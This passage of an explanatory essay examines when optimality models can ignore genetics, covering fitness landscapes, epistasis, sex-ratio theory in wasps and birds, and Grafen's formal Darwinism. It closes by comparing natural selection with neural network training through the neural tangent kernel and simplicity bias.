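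The mutation was therefore probably slightly beneficial from the start, but its benefit was too small for it to survive competition from other beneficial mutations. These bacteria don't have sex, so two beneficial mutations in different cells can't end up in the same cell. If one lineage leaves 1% more descendants per generation than the original strain and another leaves 10% more, the first falls behind the second by a factor of about 5,000 in 100 generations. Lineages with mutations that improved growth on glucose outcompeted the early citrate users, and some of those mutations made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly beneficial again at a time when the population was adapting more slowly, and the first citrate users lasted long enough to improve.

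This is the clearest experimental case of a population missing a much better form for a long time because of the order of its mutations. An optimality model that included citrate as a possible food would have been wrong about this population for 31,000 generations, and would still have been wrong about the other 11 when Leon and colleagues wrote, 30 years into the experiment.

### A hormone receptor that couldn't go back

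Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, studied a much older sequence of mutations. The glucocorticoid receptor is a protein that switches genes on when it binds the stress hormone cortisol. They used living species to infer the amino acid sequences of two of its ancestors, then made both proteins. The older one responded to cortisol and, more strongly, to two other hormones. The younger one, from about 40 million years later, responded only to cortisol.

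The two ancestors differ by 37 amino acid changes. Two of these changes were enough to switch the older receptor's preference to cortisol, and five others completed the new function. Undoing all seven in the younger receptor produced a receptor that responded to no hormone, instead of restoring the old function as expected if the process were reversible.

Reversing the two original mutations alone didn't restore the receptor's old function because of five later mutations. The original two had moved part of the protein to a new position, and the later five either fitted that position better or made no difference to it. When the part returned to its old position, the five clashed with it or failed to support it. When Bridgham and colleagues reversed these five as well, the receptor again responded to all three hormones.

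Selection for the old function would be very unlikely to retrace this route. Reversing the five blocking mutations first does not restore the old function and usually damages the receptor, while reversing the two original mutations first destroys it. Bridgham and colleagues tested only direct reversal, so other mutations might open another route back, but any such mutation would have to make both the old and the new positions work.

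The result shows that selection can't always return a protein to an earlier form. It isn't evidence of a population stuck below its optimum, because it doesn't show that any living animal would be better off with the old receptor. Epistasis can also open routes to new functions. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* examined the DNA-binding part of a related receptor and concluded that interactions between mutations there opened more of these routes than they closed.

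### Landscapes with hundreds of peaks

Five mutations give only 32 genotypes, and researchers can now measure far more. In 2023, Andrei Papkou, Andreas Wagner and colleagues edited nine neighbouring DNA letters in the gene for the *E. coli* enzyme mentioned above and measured growth in the presence of an antibiotic that attacks it. *How far can you go*, a 2026 review, reports that the experiment covered more than 260,000 genotypes, of which 17,774 (6.8%) were viable. Papkou and colleagues counted 514 peaks, but populations could reach the highest ones along many paths of steadily rising fitness. Many starting points could lead to several different peaks, so chance had a large influence on where a population ended up.

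The same review describes another study of this enzyme, by D'Costa and colleagues, which also found extensive epistasis. Even so, a population could climb to the highest peak from most starting sequences. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* reports a similar result for the DNA sites where the bacterial protein TetR binds to switch genes off.

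*The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* reports simulations of RNA molecules, which fold into shapes when their letters pair up. The simulations compared the natural pairing rules with nine invented alternatives. For each of the ten sets of rules, the researchers created 200 landscapes by giving the shapes random fitnesses, and started 1,000 populations at random places on each landscape. On average, more than 80% of populations reached the highest fitness with the natural rules and two of the alternatives, and more than 70% did with three others. Fewer reached it with the remaining four. The arrangement of genotypes in the genotype–phenotype map therefore affects how easily a population can reach the highest fitness.

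Populations often avoid lesser peaks partly because each genotype has so many neighbours. If fitnesses were random, a genotype with k neighbours would have a 1/(k + 1) chance of being fitter than all of them. With five loci and two alleles at each, a genotype has five neighbours, so the chance is one in six. A stretch of nine DNA letters has 27 neighbours, since each letter can change to three others, so the chance is one in 28, and the full set of possible sequences would have more than 9,000 peaks. The real landscape has far fewer because similar genotypes tend to have similar fitnesses.

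These maps cover a tiny part of one genome, usually in one environment. Saona and colleagues note that adding more loci may show that two peaks in a small map lie on the same ridge. Nobody has a comparable map for clutch size or aggression. Springer and colleagues suggest studying behaviour that depends on direct contact between molecules, such as recognition between sperm and egg proteins, because researchers can then test, one mutation at a time, whether genetics changes the end point of selection.

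### Ways round a valley

In the invented example, the population took an indirect path, in which mutation C spread and then disappeared. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* describes such detours in a real protein in which researchers varied four sites. Populations can also get past a harmful intermediate in other ways.

**Drift.** A harmful mutation can take over a small population by chance. In a haploid population of N individuals, a single new mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s eventually takes over with a probability of

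(e²ˢ − 1) / (e²ᴺˢ − 1)

If the intermediate mutation reduces fitness by 1% (s = 0.01), its probability of fixing is about one in 300 in a population of 100, compared with one in 100 for a mutation with no effect on fitness. In a population of 1,000, the probability falls to about one in 24 billion. Drift therefore helps only small populations cross a fitness valley, unless the intermediate is almost harmless.

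Large populations can also acquire both mutations without the first becoming common. Selection keeps a harmful mutation rare but doesn't remove it completely, so the second mutation may occur in one of the few carriers. If each mutation occurs at a rate μ, carriers of the first make up about μ/s of the population, and roughly Nμ²/s double mutants appear per generation. With μ at one in 100 million and s at 0.01, a billion bacteria would produce one about every 100,000 generations. A million birds would take about 100 million generations, so this route matters much more for microbes than for the animals that behavioural ecologists study.

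Recombination can bring together mutations that arose in different individuals, which couldn't happen in the bacteria in Lenski's flasks. But it also breaks up combinations that work well. In the reciprocal example, AB has a fitness of 1.5 against 1.0 for ab. While AB is rare, nearly all its partners are ab. If the loci are on different chromosomes, recombination splits A from B half the time, so an AB individual leaves only 0.75 AB offspring (1.5 × 0.5) for each ab offspring left by an ab individual. AB therefore disappears even though it is 50% fitter. It can spread from rarity only if recombination splits A from B less than a third of the time.

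This conflict also lowered mean fitness in the two-locus model of heterozygote advantage, and it leaves the population stuck in the way Hellman and Edhan describe.

**Changing environments.** A mutation that is harmful in one environment may be beneficial in another. Suppose a run of good summers raises every great tit chick's chance of survival by 0.2. The birds stuck at seven eggs now raise 4.9 chicks, and those with mutation A, which lay 11, raise 5.5, so mutation A spreads. When ordinary summers return, 11 eggs are too many, and mutation B spreads because it brings the clutch down to eight, the optimum that the population couldn't reach while conditions stayed constant.

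de Vos, Poelwijk and colleagues (2013), in *Environmental Dependence of Genetic Constraint*, found this effect in a bacterial protein that controls whether cells make the enzymes for digesting lactose. They reconstructed the mutations that led to three variants with a reversed response to the chemical that normally switches those genes on. Some of the essential steps were closed to selection in one environment but open in another. However, a changing environment can also make a beneficial step harmful, so it doesn't always help a population to reach a better form.

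### When the climb itself takes too long

A landscape with a single peak can still keep a population from its optimum if the climb is long enough. Write 0 for the original allele at a locus and 1 for the mutant, and suppose that fitness rises at each step of this sequence:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

The best genotype, 100, is one mutation away from the start, but a population can pass through all eight genotypes on the way there. With 20 loci, the same pattern allows a climb of more than a million steps, which would take more than 100 million generations if each mutation took 100 generations to spread.

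In this example, the population would probably take a shortcut. In 2019, however, Artem Kaznatcheev used methods from computer science to prove that shortcuts don't always help. On some single-peaked landscapes, with sign epistasis but no reciprocal sign epistasis, a population that evolves one beneficial mutation at a time needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of loci. He also showed that on some landscapes with reciprocal sign epistasis, no evolutionary process can quickly find even a local peak. The second result depends on a conjecture that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

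This objection to the gambit differs from the others in this section. On one of Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes, the population keeps improving but doesn't reach any of Hammerstein's "final stops" in a realistic time.

Kaznatcheev proved that hard landscapes are mathematically possible but left open how common they are in nature. Lenski's bacteria were still gaining fitness after tens of thousands of generations, as Kaznatcheev would expect on a hard landscape, but a population might also keep improving because the peak is far away. Measured landscapes can't yet show how common hard ones are, because the proofs concern how the length of the climb grows as loci are added, and even the largest covers only a few sites in one gene.

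## When can the genetics safely be ignored?

Any of the reasons above can keep a population off its optimum, yet some models that leave out genetics have predicted traits accurately. The best examples are models of how many sons and daughters a mother should have.

### Sex ratios in wasps

One or more female fig wasps, called foundresses, enter a fig and lay their eggs. The young mate with one another there, and the daughters then fly off to lay eggs elsewhere. The sons of a lone foundress compete only with their brothers, so she does best with just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. When other foundresses are present, her sons can also mate with the other foundresses' daughters, so sons become more valuable. William Hamilton described this effect, local mate competition, in 1967.

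Suppose that n foundresses lay equal numbers of eggs. One makes a fraction x of hers male, and the rest make a fraction s male. Her success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with, since each gives her about the same number of grandchildren. Counting in clutches, that is

W = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)s)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

When two foundresses share a patch and one has 25% sons (s = 0.25), the other's fitness is 1.5 if she also has 25% sons, 1.37 if she has 10%, and 1.33 if she has 50%, so 25% is an ESS. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* gives the ESS for n foundresses as (n − 1)/2n under both haploid and diploid inheritance.

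Wasps are haplodiploid: fertilised eggs become daughters with two copies of each gene, and unfertilised eggs become sons with one. *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains that inbreeding makes a haplodiploid mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which favours even more daughters. Hamilton's formula for this case is (n − 1)(2n − 1)/[n(4n − 1)]. The observed figures are typical values across fig wasps from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*:

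| Foundresses | Sons predicted, simple inheritance | Sons predicted, haplodiploid | Sons observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough to mate | Just enough to mate | About 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |
| Many | 50% | 50% | About 50% |

Using the real form of inheritance changes the prediction by less than four percentage points. The observations are too rough to show which formula is better, because the exact prediction also depends on inbreeding and on how much brood sizes vary.

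The wasps probably get close to these values without counting one another. Females lay most of their male eggs early, and each lays fewer eggs when others are present. If a wasp always lays ten sons and then only daughters, for example, sons make up 10% of a brood of 100, 25% of a brood of 40 and 40% of a brood of 25. The model predicts the result without including this rule or the genes behind it.

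Fig wasps are a favourable case for the gambit. A haplodiploid mother can choose the sex of each egg by fertilising it or not, so her form of inheritance doesn't rule out any sex ratio. Sex allocation theory has also done well in parasitoid wasps, where *Beyond sex allocation* credits it with "enormous predictive success".

It has also failed badly. In the parasitoid *Sclerodermus harmandi*, several foundresses may share a host, but only 3.2% of the young in 110 groups were male, according to *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids*. Each foundress produced about 0.8 sons, however many others were there. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, extended the theory to mothers who may share a host with their sisters, because wasps in this family respond to kinship as well as to the number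 of foundresses. But in earlier models, kinship made only a small difference, so it may not explain why there are so few sons. Biologists have mostly looked for the explanation in the wasps' social lives. If the theory has the payoffs wrong, its prediction would fail even if the gambit held.

### Sex ratios in birds

Birds are a harder test, because their sex chromosomes determine a chick's sex. Random sorting of these chromosomes should produce about half sons, whatever ratio would be best for the mother. In *Constraints in the Evolution of Sex Ratio Adjustment* (2002), West and Sheldon examined how much this limits birds' ability to adjust the sex ratio.

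West and Sheldon used only cases in which theory predicts the direction of the sex ratio shift. Female birds with attractive mates should have more sons, because sons gain more than daughters from an attractive father. In bird species where one sex stays to help raise later broods, parents without helpers should have more young of that sex. They compared these birds with parasitoid wasps, which should lay sons on small hosts and daughters on large ones. Some of these wasps kill or paralyse the host, so its size is a reliable guide to how much food the larva will have. Others let the host keep growing, so its size is a less reliable guide.

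| Group | Species | Average correlation in the predicted direction | Variation in sex ratio explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasps whose hosts stop growing | 28 | 0.44 | 19% |
| Wasps whose hosts keep growing | 28 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Birds responding to helpers | 4 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Birds responding to their mate's attractiveness | 8 | 0.19 | 4% |

Birds with helpers adjusted their broods about as much as the wasps with the most reliable information. West and Sheldon concluded that sex chromosomes don't necessarily prevent adjustment and that the predictability of the environment matters. They proposed treating precision as a trait with its own benefits and drawbacks, so that a mother should adjust her sex ratio until greater precision would lower her overall fitness.

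The bird evidence is much thinner than the wasp evidence. Adding 39 unpublished species with an average effect of zero would make the result across all 12 species non-significant. By the rule of thumb West and Sheldon used, it should take at least 70. But a study would need a sample of about 120 to have an 80% chance of detecting an average-sized effect in birds, and only two of the 17 studies were that large. Many of the studies that found no effect could therefore have missed a real one.

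A correlation in the right direction also doesn't show that birds produce the best sex ratio, so the birds support the gambit less strongly than the fig wasps do. *Sex-ratio adjustment when relatives interact*, a later comparison by West, Shuker and Sheldon, again found adjustment in the predicted direction in species with supposedly restrictive forms of sex determination. However, vertebrates with sex chromosomes adjusted less than haplodiploid species. Sex chromosomes seem to make adjustment less precise without preventing it.

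### Mechanism as a limit on adaptation

West and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend the field as a whole. Viruses that block immune signals, bacteria that release molecules to collect iron, and birds that feed their siblings all help others through different mechanisms. Biologists could explain all three by high relatedness within groups because they ignored the mechanisms and compared the fitness that helpers lose with the fitness that recipients gain.

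Mechanism can help explain mistakes in sex allocation. Females of the parasitoid *Nasonia vitripennis* judge how many other mothers are present from the eggs they find, so the order in which females arrive can mislead them. Fig wasps are less accurate at producing the best sex ratio when the number of females laying eggs in a fig is one their species rarely encounters. This probably reflects weak selection, since mistakes in rare situations have little effect on a lineage's reproductive success.

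Both examples involve limits on information or on the strength of selection, which a modeller can often add to an optimality model. Heterozygote advantage is harder to add because parents with the best phenotype still produce some offspring that lack it.

### How close are populations to their optima?

Few traits have an optimum as easy to calculate as a sex ratio, but biologists can also study how traits change over time. In *Resolving the Paradox of Stasis*, Estes and Arnold (2007) analyzed 2,639 measurements of how far a population's average had moved, over intervals ranging from one generation to ten million. On logarithmic scales, the slope of divergence against time was only 0.044, so an interval ten million times longer had about twice the divergence. Under drift alone, typical divergence grows with the square root of time, so it would be more than 3,000 times greater.

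Of six models compared with these data, only one fitted across all timescales. In that model, populations follow an optimum that moves within fixed limits. The models with drift alone, several other kinds of moving optimum, or shifts between peaks failed on most or all timescales.

This result favours the gambit because it suggests that populations usually follow their optima. Estes and Arnold doubt that genetic constraints explain such long periods with little change. Most traits have plenty of genetic variation, living populations often adapt quickly, and the constraints themselves can evolve. In their type of model, a population closes this fraction of its distance to the optimum each generation:

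h²σ² / (ω² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the trait, and ω² is larger when selection is weaker. With a heritability of 0.4, a population under selection classed as very weak (ω² = 99 when σ² = 1) closes half the distance to the optimum in about 173 generations. Under very strong selection (ω² = 1), it takes about three.

However, the model follows one trait at a time and assumes that its genetic variance stays constant. A good fit also doesn't identify what keeps the trait within its limits, which could be a moving optimum or the hidden costs that Brändén and De Lisle found in flies with unusual wings.

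Biologists can estimate how far a living population is from its optimum by dividing the slope of fitness against the trait by the curvature. If the standardised slope is 0.1 and the standardised curvature is −0.05, the population is two standard deviations from the optimum. But the curvature is hard to measure, and if its true value could be anywhere between −0.1 and zero, the distance could be anything from one standard deviation upwards.

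*Solving the Paradox of Stasis* tested this problem by simulating a population under constant stabilizing selection and sampling it as a field biologist would. The selection was seldom detectable in these samples, because nearly all individuals in a well-adapted population have about the same fitness. Failing to detect stabilizing selection is therefore weak evidence against an optimum.

Other field evidence gives less support for ignoring the genetics. Coulson (2021) notes that many heritable traits in wild animals, including body size and the timing of birth, are under directional selection but don't evolve as predicted. A population at its optimum should show no directional selection. Differences in feeding may have biased the measurements of selection, or the populations may really be away from their optima.

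Genetic variance in fitness shows how quickly a population can adapt. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930) implies that changes in allele frequencies raise mean fitness each generation by a proportion equal to the additive genetic variance in relative fitness, if the average effects of the alleles stay the same. A variance of 0.1 would mean a 10% rise. In *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, Bonnet et al. (2022) estimated this variance from long-term records of 19 wild bird and mammal populations. It varied between populations but was often substantial, and averaged twice the earlier estimates. They conclude that adaptation may partly offset the effects of environmental change.

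This means many populations have enough heritable variation to adapt quickly, which supports the gambit. But a population that had settled at its optimum would have no additive variance in fitness, except what mutation and migration kept adding. A large variance therefore suggests that these populations are still adapting, perhaps to an environment that keeps changing. Zero variance wouldn't prove that a population was at its optimum, though. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, the two alleles have the same average fitness, so the additive variance is zero even though people with different genotypes have very different chances of survival.

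### What formal Darwinism proves

Since 1999, Grafen has tried to connect population genetics to optimization with mathematical proofs, a project he calls formal Darwinism. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970:

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(wᵢΔpᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the number of successful eggs or sperm that individual i produces, and pᵢ is the frequency of an allele in that individual. Bars denote population averages. The last term is the average effect of any difference between parents and their eggs or sperm. It is zero on average if inheritance is fair and there is no mutation, and an allele then becomes more common only if its carriers tend to leave more offspring.

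Grafen combines this with a list of available phenotypes and the fitness of each. If every individual has the best phenotype on the list, they are all equally fit, so no allele can covary with fitness. No alternative on the list would do better either. He also proves the converse. If no conceivable allele covaries with fitness, all individuals must be equally fit. If no alternative would do better either, they must all have the best phenotype.

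Grafen's condition covers every conceivable allele, including ones that don't exist, so it doesn't hold at the sickle-cell equilibrium. Neither real allele covaries with fitness there, but an imaginary allele found only in people with one sickle-cell copy would.

Birch points out in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that meeting this condition is not the same as being at a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell population is stable but doesn't meet the condition. The invented great tits would meet it but not be stable if every bird were a heterozygote that laid eight eggs.

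| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If everyone has the best available phenotype, no allele covaries with fitness and no alternative would do better | Proved, along with the converse |
| If individuals differ in fitness, each allele changes according to its covariance with fitness | Proved |
| In a stable population, everyone has the best phenotype | Not proved, and false under heterozygote advantage |
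| Selection moves populations towards the best phenotype | Not proved, and false in some models |
| Exceptions are rare in nature | Not addressed by the proofs |

The proofs in the first two rows assume fair inheritance, no mutation, and that every individual faces the same problem. The fourth claim can fail in a game like rock-paper-scissors, because each strategy can spread by beating the one that is common at the time. The population may then cycle through the strategies without getting closer to an optimum.

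Grafen acknowledged in 2008 that his results don't state when to expect optimal individuals, "nor even whether that is to be expected", though he thought they suggested that populations in equilibrium would be close to optimal much of the time. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, reply that his results would hold even if genetic constraints were everywhere. They also question his description of heterozygote advantage as "exceptional", since interactions between alleles are common. They argue that if optimality models work well in practice, the models are justified by that success and not by Grafen's theorems.

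Their criticism is right. The theorems show that the idea of an individual maximizing its fitness is consistent with population genetics, but behavioural ecologists also need selection to bring populations to that state. Hammerstein's argument that new mutations eventually remove genetic obstacles would help, but Grafen's proofs leave mutation out, so they can't show that this happens. Birch adds that Hammerstein's argument works only if the environment stays the same long enough and the genetic system can change enough.

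Social behaviour can make an individual's success depend on how common its type is. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that selection then maximizes anything closely related to fitness. For behaviour between relatives, Grafen relies on inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its own offspring and on those of others, weighted by relatedness. In the simplest case, helping spreads when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper.

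In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that this rule isn't exact in every model, but defend it because researchers can use it without knowing the genetics of the trait. The rule assumes that the effects of different actions add up. The effects don't add up in Osinga and Marshall's game, because two cooperators also earn a bonus. At a relatedness of 0.23, the rule gives the right answer for that game if each role has its own locus, but the wrong one if a single locus controls both.

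Birch suggests identifying the conditions under which selection produces optimal phenotypes and testing whether particular populations have met them. Grafen also named this as a direction for future work, so the two agree more than the dispute over the theorems suggests.

### A checklist

Five questions help to decide whether a researcher can leave the genetics out:

| Question | Genetics matters less if | Genetics matters more if |
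|---|---|---|
| How long has the environment been the same? | Much longer than the population needs to adapt | It changed recently or is still changing |
| How many genes affect the trait? | Many genes with small effects | One or two genes, or an inversion |
| How strong is selection on the trait? | Mistakes are common and costly | The situation is rare or mistakes cost little |
| How many peaks or stable outcomes are there? | One | Several |
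| What does the model predict? | An end point | A rate of change or a route |

The first and third questions are best considered together. In Estes and Arnold's type of model, with a heritability of 0.4, a population needs about 14 generations to close 95% of the distance to its optimum under very strong selection, and about 750 under very weak selection. A genetic correlation can make the approach much slower, and if the optimum keeps moving, the population may never catch up. An optimality model may therefore not apply to a bird that breeds once a year in a field cleared only 50 years ago.

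The number of genes matters because when one gene has a large effect, it is more likely that only heterozygotes have the best phenotype. When many genes affect a trait, different combinations can produce the same phenotype, and some of them breed true. But having many genes doesn't guarantee variation in the direction selection favours. The invented birds might have hundreds of genes for wing length and mass and still struggle to evolve long wings and light bodies.

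When a model has several stable outcomes, a researcher can identify them without genetics, but predicting which one a population will reach may require knowing the number of loci, the starting frequencies and the pattern of mutation. A researcher can still use a model without genetics to check whether an observed behaviour is one of the possible outcomes.

A bad answer to just one of the five questions can be enough to make a prediction fail. For fig wasps, all five answers are good, at least for the numbers of foundresses they usually meet. For the ruff's mating types, the second answer is bad because the types depend on an inversion. For the partridge pea, the first and last answers are bad because Etterson and Shaw asked whether it could evolve as fast as the climate changed.

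The checklist can't reveal a mistake in the payoffs, such as the one that made a clutch of ten look best for the great tit.

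## How far does the comparison with neural network training hold?

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, improve in small steps as populations do, and their structure likewise makes some changes easier than others. Several researchers have argued that network training and evolution are the same kind of process. If they are right, the genetic obstacles that keep a population off its optimum should have counterparts in training.

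A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for how likely the photograph is to show a cat. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, billions of them in the largest networks. Developers collect examples for which they know the right output and use a loss function to measure how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Gradient descent calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step many times.

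### The same equation twice

In Lande's equation, Δz = Gβ, the matrix G depends on how genes affect development, as Milocco and Uller showed. If J is a table of how much each trait changes when each genetic factor changes slightly, and M holds the variances and covariances of those factors in the population, then

Δz = JMJᵀβ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. (The fly wing researchers used M for something else, the variance that mutation adds.)

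For a network, let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. Gradient descent with step size η changes the parameters by −ηJᵀg. The outputs therefore change by

Δf = −ηJJᵀg

The minus sign is there because training lowers a loss while selection raises fitness. The matrix JJᵀ, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the neural tangent kernel, corresponds to G.

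| | Evolution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Average traits | Outputs for each input |
| What lies underneath | Genes | Parameters |
| What pushes | Selection gradient, β | Gradient of the loss, −g |
| What filters the push | G = JMJᵀ | Neural tangent kernel, JJᵀ |

An invented network with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, can match the genetic correlation of 0.9 between the birds' wing length and body mass. It gives each photograph the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements of the photograph. One photograph measures (0.975, 0.224) and the other (0.975, −0.224), so they look very similar. The kernel's entries are then about 1 for each photograph with itself and 0.9 between the two, as in the birds' G.

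Suppose that the loss is half the sum of the squared errors and the step size is 0.02. If both scores need to rise by 1, each step closes 3.8% of the gap. If one needs to rise by 1 and the other needs to fall by 1, each step closes only 0.2%, so the network needs about 500 steps to make the progress it made in 26 steps in the first case. These figures are the same as the birds' figures for evolving along g_max and across it.

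Some combinations of scores can also be impossible to reach. If we add a third photograph that measures (1, 0), its score will always be 1.026 times the average of the other two, whatever the parameters. Training can't change that ratio, just as selection couldn't give the birds long wings and light bodies when the covariance was 1.

Modern networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so closed directions are less of a problem. Jacot and colleagues proved that, for certain networks with at least two layers and inputs of a standard length, the kernel has no closed directions when the layers are infinitely wide. Such a network eventually reaches the lowest possible loss. Its error shrinks fastest in the directions where the kernel's eigenvalues are largest, and *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the smallest eigenvalue sets the overall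 speed. In the terms used for G, the constraint is relative, not absolute, because it slows learning in some directions without preventing it.

The kind of covariance that slowed the birds' evolution is useful in a network. If we train the tiny network on only the first photograph until its score is 1, the second photograph's score rises to 0.9, although we didn't train on it. This effect, which biologists would call a correlated response to selection and developers call generalization, is the reason for training a network.

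The developer can also change the filter. Many optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into steps, first multiply the gradient by a matrix P, which changes the kernel to JPJᵀ. P has the same place in this formula as the genetic covariances have in the formula for G. In the tiny network, making the steps for w₂ 19 times as large would make learning equally fast in both directions. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also tends to even out the speeds, because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Rescaling the steps works this neatly only because each parameter in this network controls one of the two directions.

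The kernel stays constant during training only if the network is infinitely wide. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) points out that such a network can only fit the data with its initial kernel. In real networks J changes as the parameters change, so the kernel does too, just as G changes when genes and traits are not proportional. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, think it likely that networks outperform fixed kernels on large datasets because training changes which input features they respond to. The comparison with a constant G is therefore least accurate for the networks that people most want to understand.

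### Evolution described as learning

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has made the most general version of the comparison. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, which Grafen used to connect population genetics with optimality, and rewrites it as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of traits or parameters. The force f is the slope of performance, the metric M stretches or shrinks movement in each direction, b covers changes such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In Lande's equation, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, and b and ξ are absent. In gradient descent, M scales every parameter by the same number, with no covariances. Adam adds momentum and scales each parameter by a different number.

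Frank compares traits with parameters, whereas the kernel comparison matches traits with outputs and genes with parameters. The choice matters because gradient descent treats all parameters alike and the correlations appear only in the outputs. Both versions imply that a population or an algorithm can't move in a direction in which its metric is zero.

Frank describes his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so no experiment could refute it. It organises what we know about each process, but it can't show that a finding about one will hold for the other.

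The replicator equation is also algebraically equivalent to Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, then divides by the average for all hypotheses. The replicator equation does the same to the share of a strategy, with fitness in place of predictive success. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* builds on this equivalence. The eight-egg allele took 38 generations to reach a majority. By the same arithmetic, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a thousand would need 38 pieces of evidence, each favouring it by 1.2 to 1, to become more likely than not. In a diploid population, the equivalence holds for the alleles but not for the genotypes.

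Other researchers make claims that simulations can test. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, simulated organisms whose genes regulate one another as they develop. There were 16 possible body patterns, each a combination of features such as having or lacking front wings. Selection favoured only three of them, switching between the three at regular intervals. The researchers then checked which patterns the evolved developmental system tended to produce without further selection.

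When the target switched about every two generations, the organisms evolved a single compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it switched every four million generations, they produced only the first target. When it switched every 40,000 generations, they produced all three, along with three others that selection had never favoured. They did not produce all 16 at any interval.

In machine learning, this failure is called overfitting: a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In the simulations, the organisms' fit to past targets kept improving while their fit to unseen ones got worse. Kouvaris and colleagues tried remedies that developers use. Adding random noise to the targets delayed the problem, and a fitness penalty for strong connections between genes stopped it from getting worse. A penalty that favoured fewer connections solved it, and the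 organisms produced all 16 patterns, but if that penalty was too high, they learnt nothing.

These simulations support the idea that selection can shape G so that it predicts where a species will evolve next. They also show that a history of selection can leave variation that suits only the past. The last remedy succeeded completely partly because the 16 patterns were made of independent parts, which a developmental system with few connections was bound to suit. Nobody has shown that real environments change in such an orderly way, or that gene connections reduce fitness by the right amount.

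*Evolutionary Connectionism* goes further, calling the evolution of development equivalent to a form of learning that strengthens useful correlations. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry developed that argument in 2016. *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) derives natural selection itself from a general theory of learning. For a biologist who wants to know whether a population will reach its optimum, the simulations are more useful than either theory because they show conditions under which it would.

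### Simple outputs in both maps

In the simulated cooperation games, the outcome depended on which strategies mutation produced most often. The physicist Ard Louis and his colleagues argue that the genotype–phenotype map generally favours simple phenotypes, and that the map from a neural network's parameters to its behaviour also favours simple outputs.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues simulated square tiles that stick together into larger shapes, a simple model of how proteins assemble (*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, 2022). A genome specifies which edges stick to which. Selection favoured shapes of 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit. The 17 most symmetrical ones, about one in a million, made up roughly 30% of the shapes that took over populations.

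A symmetrical shape repeats the same part, so it needs fewer instructions, and the rest of the genome can take any value without changing the result. If a genome is a string of zeros and ones, about 1,000 times as many genomes produce a shape that needs ten fewer digits, so random mutation will produce it much more often.

Natural RNA shows the same pattern. Molecules 30 letters long can fold into about three million shapes, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them. Johnston and colleagues predicted how common each shape was by generating random sequences and folding them on a computer. The predicted and natural frequencies had a correlation of 0.71, which rose to 0.92 for broader categories of shape in molecules 100 letters long.

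Mingard and colleagues tested the corresponding claim for networks. Their task had seven yes-or-no inputs, which gives 128 combinations, and they trained networks on the right answers to 64 of them. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, ways to answer the other 64, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on those 64.

The networks did much better than that when the right rule was simple. Mingard and colleagues then weakened the preference for simplicity by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, keeping the layers and training procedure the same. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly. The original networks tended to learn rules simpler than the true one, while the altered networks tended to learn more complex ones and so made many more mistakes on simple tasks. Both did badly on very complex tasks.

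A small change in the preference for simple rules has a large effect because complex rules are so numerous. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of rules and halves the chance that a random network follows any particular one, the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity are equally likely. If it divides that chance by 1.87 instead, rules with a complexity of 100 are together about 29 times as likely as rules with a complexity of 50. In the altered networks, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than an average rule, but this did not offset the much larger number of complex rules.

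Mingard and colleagues found the same effect, measured less precisely, when they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), an earlier paper from the same line of work, acknowledges that the theory explains why a biased map should favour simplicity, but not why networks are biased.

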